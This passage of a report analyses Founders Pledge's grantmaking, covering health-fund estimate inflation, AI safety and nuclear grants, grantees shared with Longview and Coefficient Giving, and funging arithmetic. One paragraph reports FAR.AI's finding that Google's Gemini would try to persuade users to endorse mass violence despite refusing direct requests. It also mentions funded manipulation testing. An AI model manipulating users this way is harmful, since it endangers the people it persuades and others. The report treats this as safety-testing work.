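where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. With standard deviations of 3 for both, the share is 9 / (9 + 9), or 50 percent. If the true values have a standard deviation of 6, it rises to 36 / (36 + 9), or 80 percent. The table applies this to choosing 16 projects out of 100, with the error kept at 3.

| Standard deviation of true values | Estimated advantage of the chosen 16 | Real advantage | Share that is real |
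|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 4.6 | Almost 0 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 6 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 80% |

For a fund with a 10x bar, the difference can determine whether a grant should go ahead. For example, the average candidate might be worth 6x, and a BOTEC might estimate one of them at 12x. If half of that estimated advantage is real, the best guess is 9x, which is below the bar. If 80 percent is real, the best guess is 10.8x, which is above it.

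It isn't known how widely the GHDF's candidates really differed. Health programs vary enormously, which helps Lerner's case, but an incubator or another funder had already screened many of the fund's candidates, so they were probably more alike. Estimates for young charities also tend to be rough, and both the similarity and the rough estimates make the inflation worse. Founders Pledge estimated that the GHDF's 2023 grants did as much good as giving $37.2 million to people in need, about 38 times what the fund spent, and that figure is probably too high for the same reason.

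Lerner also argued that good estimates use cautious inputs, which would offset some of the inflation. That is sound advice, but all three problems that Giving What We Can found made the grants look better than they were.

### The relaunched health fund

Founders Pledge renamed the GHDF the Catalytic Impact Fund in September 2025 and gave it a new strategy under Katrina Sill. A separate fund, the Rapid Response Fund, closed on 31 August 2025. It was an emergency effort with the charity The Life You Can Save after the United States cut foreign aid, and it raised and spent over $13 million in about six months, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Health & Development Program*.

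The new strategy favors relatively small grants that could change a whole system or attract much larger sums. One of the first helped the Clinton Health Access Initiative place advisers with African governments that were revising their health budgets. According to Giving What We Can, the fund aims for an average grant to be at least 15x cash. That would leave more room for error than a 10x bar, but only if the estimates are careful, and the effects of influencing governments are harder to estimate than those of delivering malaria nets. Giving What We Can still lists the fund without recommending it, based on the 2024 evaluation. The team has changed since then, with Mc Gugan joining from GiveWell, so that evaluation is a less reliable guide to the fund's current work.

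### No verdict yet on the GCR Fund

As of August 2026, Giving What We Can had not evaluated the GCR Fund, which makes Founders Pledge's AI grants. It once recommended the fund, but stopped after deciding to recommend only funds from evaluators it had examined. In November 2023, it hoped to examine the fund the following year (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, footnote). Its 2024 round covered global health and animal welfare instead, and its 2025 round covered only global health.

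Longview's fund did pass in 2023, but there was no equivalent of GiveWell to compare it with. Townsend, who worked at Giving What We Can, could see at least part of the reasoning behind six of Longview's grants or grant investigations. He judged that its process was solid and its network unusually wide, and he knew of no clearly better option for donors. Experts often disagreed, however, about whether a grant did good or harm. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund in 2022 and asked Longview to run it.

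Giving What We Can recommended that fund alongside EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports smaller and more technical projects. Both funds are now closing. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that has a new team and a somewhat different scope, so Giving What We Can won't carry over its earlier recommendation to the new fund.

Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of work on catastrophic risks for 2026, but only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Results are planned by December. Giving What We Can did not name the other seven, so it is unclear whether Founders Pledge was among them. It plans a larger round in early 2027 and describes the GCR Fund as a candidate for future evaluation. Until then, it presents the GCR Fund as a promising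 alternative for donors who want to do their own research, but Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the money it receives from October 2026 until the 2027 results are in.

The GHDF's result is weak evidence about the AI grants, which involve different staff and outcomes that are much harder to measure. Some of the same concerns could still apply, because Lerner, who defended accepting more errors in small grants, also leads the catastrophic risks program. The GCR Fund, like the GHDF, has also lost the manager who built its record.

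An evaluation would also have to consider funging, where one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient. Townsend found that many of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants went to projects that someone else would have funded, often another donor whom Longview advised. A donation to the fund might therefore in effect pay for something else, so he looked at Longview's other grantmaking and at how well Longview coordinated with other funders. The GCR Fund works in the same small field, so an evaluator would need to know what Longview and Coefficient Giving would have done without it.

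## Joint funding with Longview and shared grantees in AI safety

Founders Pledge and Longview have one formal joint funding effort, on nuclear risk. In AI safety and governance they make grants separately, sometimes to the same organizations. Coefficient Giving has given several of those organizations much more than either funder has.

The GCR Fund granted $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million that year, and Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, over 200 times the GCR Fund's total for 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds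 the field, estimates that Longview will direct about $350 million in 2026. The digest's list of eleven funders doesn't include Founders Pledge.

The GCR Fund doesn't seem to be limited by money. Donors gave it $8.25 million in 2025, about five times what it granted, and it still had nearly $7.5 million in early December, some of which had arrived late in the year. In the first half of 2026 the fund put about $965,000 into AI grants and members added $200,000, though it may have made other grants then. Coefficient Giving has a similar problem on a much larger scale, and says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. If both have more money than time to spend it well, Founders Pledge can probably help most by finding good grants that Coefficient Giving wouldn't get to.

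### Unofficial diplomacy and government capacity

In 2025, 55 percent of the GCR Fund's grant money ($930,000) went to unofficial and semi-official talks, mostly involving the United States and China. In the unofficial talks, known as "Track II" dialogues, retired officials and other experts from rival countries meet without representing their governments. They can keep talking when official relations break down and take what they learn back to policymakers.

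Several of these talks were about AI. INHR, which convenes American and Chinese experts, received $200,000 for discussions of AI agents, artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in biology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 to bring together experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies in those three Asian economies make much of the equipment that frontier AI needs, but there was no standing forum on its risks. The Institute for Security and Technology received $140,000 to plan US-China talks on superintelligence that might appeal to the current American administration.

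Founders Pledge believes INHR's talks are among the most cost-effective ways to shape international discussion of AI and biotechnology, but it gives no estimate. An estimate would be very hard to make, because a dialogue might be useful only if it helped prevent a crisis, and nobody could be sure that it had.

The fund also tries to better inform governments. It gave the Institute for Progress, a policy organization, $150,000 for a government placement on AI and biosecurity, and the Arms Control Negotiation Academy $100,000 to add advanced AI to its curriculum. Founders Pledge describes itself in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* as one of the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy on these risks. That is plausible in such a small field, but Longview also funds such work. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, paid for US-China discussions of AI and arms control in 2025,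 and for programs that bring new talent into government.

The five AI grants that Founders Pledge announced for the first half of 2026 total about $1.16 million. About two thirds of the money is for testing AI models, and none of the grants pays for a dialogue between rival powers.

The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Its researchers had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone made the same request directly. Founders Pledge says Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers over frontier AI on August 2. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same problem.

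The EvalEval Coalition, a group with 400 members, received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. The same model can get different scores on the same test depending on the testing conditions, so the coalition built a common format for reporting them. The US government's testing center, CAISI, has adopted the format.

The other two grants are for defending and coordinating AI governance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety work, because Founders Pledge thinks political support for that work has weakened. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to run coordination groups for about 130 organizations. Founders Pledge writes that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of groups duplicated work and contradicted each other in public.

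### Which grantees the funders share

The table covers twelve organizations that Founders Pledge or its members have supported for work on AI or on catastrophic risks including AI. A dash means support from that funder is unconfirmed, though it may exist. This matters most for Longview. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund of that name supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but Longview offers its report on them only to people considering gifts of over $100,000.

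| Grantee | Founders Pledge and its members | Longview | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 (2026) | $100,000 (2023) | $625,000 (2022), $1.8M (2024), $28.7M (2025) |
| Apart Research | $200,000 (2026) | – | $130,050 (before 2026) |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 (2026) | – | – |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 (2026) | $150,000 (2024) | $5.1M (2024), plus a match |
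| Future Matters | $301,600 (2026) | – | – |
| INHR | $200,000 (2025) | – | – |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 (2025) | Part of $317,500 (2026), nuclear | – |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 (2025) | – | $240,597 (probably 2025) |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 (2025) | – | – |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 (2025) | – | $999,000 (2023) |
| Carnegie Endowment | $300,000, with other donors (from December 2024) | $52,000 (2023); part of $190,000 (2026), nuclear | – |
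| Global Shield | $550,000 (probably 2023) | – | $2.32M (probably 2025) |

At least eight of the twelve grantees have also received money from Longview or Coefficient Giving. In AI, Founders Pledge has more often come after other funders, although in global health it has several times supported a charity before GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported FAR.AI, Apart Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Tarbell Fellowship before Founders Pledge did.

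Funders that share a grantee can support different work there, especially at a large think tank. At the Institute for Security and Technology, Founders Pledge paid for planning talks with China, while Open Philanthropy funded work on export controls for AI chips. At the Center for a New American Security, Founders Pledge supports the Asian AI dialogue and Longview supports a study of how Russia might exploit a war elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment's project with Founders Pledge is about AI competition between the United States and China, while Longview's 2023 grant to Carnegie funded research on escalation risks.

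Global Shield, which presses governments to prepare for all kinds of global catastrophes, is the clearest case in which Founders Pledge came first. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, six members and the GCR Fund gave the advocacy organization $550,000 to fill an urgent funding gap, which let the team continue its work and launch the organization. The money probably came in 2023, when Founders Pledge listed the launch among the fund's results. The fund granted only $322,170 that year, so if all $550,000 dates from 2023, members must have given at least about $228,000 of it.

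Open Philanthropy later gave Global Shield two grants totaling $2.32 million over two years for advocacy that would begin in the United States and Australia, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield*. That is about four times the launch money. Open Philanthropy might have funded Global Shield earlier if Founders Pledge had not, but a new organization with an urgent funding gap can't count on that. This is probably the best example of Founders Pledge adding something in this field.

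Global Shield's achievements are harder to judge. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits it with driving action in Congress that led to an assessment of catastrophic risks by RAND, a research organization. In the fuller account, Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 on how to implement an existing law on these risks, RAND representatives attended, and RAND published its assessment afterward. The summit may have helped, but the timing is weak evidence that it led to the assessment. Global Shield also worked with Congress to require a new review of how the government would keep operating in an emergency, which is a more direct result.

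### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Founders Pledge and Longview started the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025 with two other grantmakers, PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Founders Pledge explains that most promising nuclear projects need more money than one funder can provide. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

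Founders Pledge describes this as pooling resources, but the announcement names the members that support each project, and no project has all of them. Members probably choose what to fund from a shared set of applications rather than voting on how to spend a common fund. Longview supports ten of the twelve projects. Founders Pledge supports one, by Inter Mediate, which builds private channels between nuclear rivals. Its partner on that project is Carnegie, so even in the consortium, Founders Pledge and Longview are not listed together on any project.

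Founders Pledge contributed about $40,000 of the $440,000 Inter Mediate award, which was less than 1 percent of the whole round. It gave far more to nuclear projects it chose itself. The largest grant of 2025 was $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, a project that grew out of Christian Ruhl's research at Founders Pledge. For such a small team, the main benefit of the consortium may be the chance to see hundreds of applications. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish grantmaker, has since joined, and the members planned a second call for spring 2026.

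The closest the two funders come to jointly supporting the same work is outside the consortium, in grants to Pacific Forum that also concern nuclear issues. Founders Pledge gave it $200,000 to restart US-China strategic nuclear talks that were close to collapse for lack of money. Longview Philanthropy gave it $50,000 for US-China dialogues in 2024.

### What a second funder adds

Because of funging, a second funder may add less than it appears to. Suppose that Founders Pledge gives an institute $200,000, and Coefficient Giving then gives it $150,000 less than it had planned. All the numbers in this example are invented. The institute is only $50,000 better off, and Coefficient Giving has $150,000 for its next-best option. If an extra dollar does 12 units of good at the institute and 8 units at the next-best option, Founders Pledge's gift achieves

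(50,000 × 12 + 150,000 × 8) / 200,000 = 9

units per dollar. Founders Pledge would do better to support a less impressive project worth 10 units per dollar that nobody else would fund.

With a matching offer, the effect runs the other way. If Coefficient Giving adds a dollar for every dollar the institute raises, the same $200,000 brings in another $200,000 that would otherwise have gone to the next-best option, and the result is

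(400,000 × 12 − 200,000 × 8) / 200,000 = 16

units per dollar.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience may be a real example of this. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund gave it $150,000 in 2024. That August, Open Philanthropy gave it £4 million over three years and offered to match its fundraising one for one, up to another £3 million, according to the funder's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 in 2026. If the match was still open and the grant qualified, it could have brought in another $100,000. But if the think tank was going to reach the £3 million limit anyway, the grant brought in no extra matching money.

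Founders Pledge's money may also have added less to polling and communications than it seems. Open Philanthropy's grant provided about $1.7 million a year in general support, which the think tank could have used for that work. If it would have done so, Founders Pledge in effect paid for whatever the think tank did with the money it saved.

The case for a second funder is weaker for FAR.AI, even though it received Founders Pledge's largest AI grant of the period. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters and argues that diverse funding protects the organization's independence and helps it survive changes in what funders want. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* includes a copy of Coefficient Giving's record, which shows that it alone gave $28,675,000 in September 2025. Unless the total was well above $30 million, Coefficient Giving supplied about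 nine tenths of it. Founders Pledge's $500,000 changes that share little, and an organization with so much money could perhaps have found $500,000 for urgent tests. The grant makes more sense if the other commitments didn't cover work for the AI Office.

Apart Research probably needed the money more. Open Philanthropy had given it two grants for weekend research competitions, but they totaled $130,050, less than Founders Pledge's one grant. Apart Research wrote that it was working at full capacity and couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more funding.

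Speed used to be a stronger reason for having small funders. Longview paid for emergency work on the EU AI Act from its public fund partly because it could make the grants quickly. But a typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. EA Funds still argues that AI safety needs many more funders who will support early projects quickly and accept failures. EA Funds has an interest in making this argument because it is launching such a fund, but Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff time supports the argument.

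A wider donor base can be valuable even when it brings no extra money. Founders Pledge gave the Tarbell Center $100,000 for about 14 stories on AI and one journalist's salary for a year, and wanted to help it find more varied funders. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* records $999,000 in 2023 for the organization that then ran the Tarbell Fellowship. Newsrooms that host Tarbell's fellows do not pay their salaries, which leaves the program open to suspicion about its donors. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticizes it on those grounds. Money from Founders Pledge won't do much to satisfy such critics, because its members are mostly technology entrepreneurs and Coefficient Giving helps pay its running costs. Founders Pledge also hoped to attract donors from across the political spectrum, who would do more to answer this criticism.

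The best argument for Founders Pledge as a second funder is that it may bring in entrepreneurs who would otherwise have given to something else. One member, the investor Erik Byrenius, writes that he used to focus on charities with proven short-term results until Founders Pledge persuaded him of the value of uncertain projects with large potential benefits. Founders Pledge picked that testimonial, so it isn't evidence of how common such changes of mind are. Founders Pledge also influences giving beyond the fund's own grants. In 2023, outside philanthropists made $5.51 million in grants that it had identified and evaluated, about 17 times what the fund granted. How much of this money was new to the field is unknown.

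Founders Pledge's members could also make AI safety funding more stable. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn depends heavily on AI, so a crash in AI companies could hurt several major funders at once. Members with companies in other industries would offer some protection, but many startups would probably lose value in the same crash.

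AI safety may have far more money if AI companies keep growing. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and Anthropic had done so by late November. Even a small part of that sum would make the GCR Fund's few million dollars matter less and make people who can find and check good grants more valuable.
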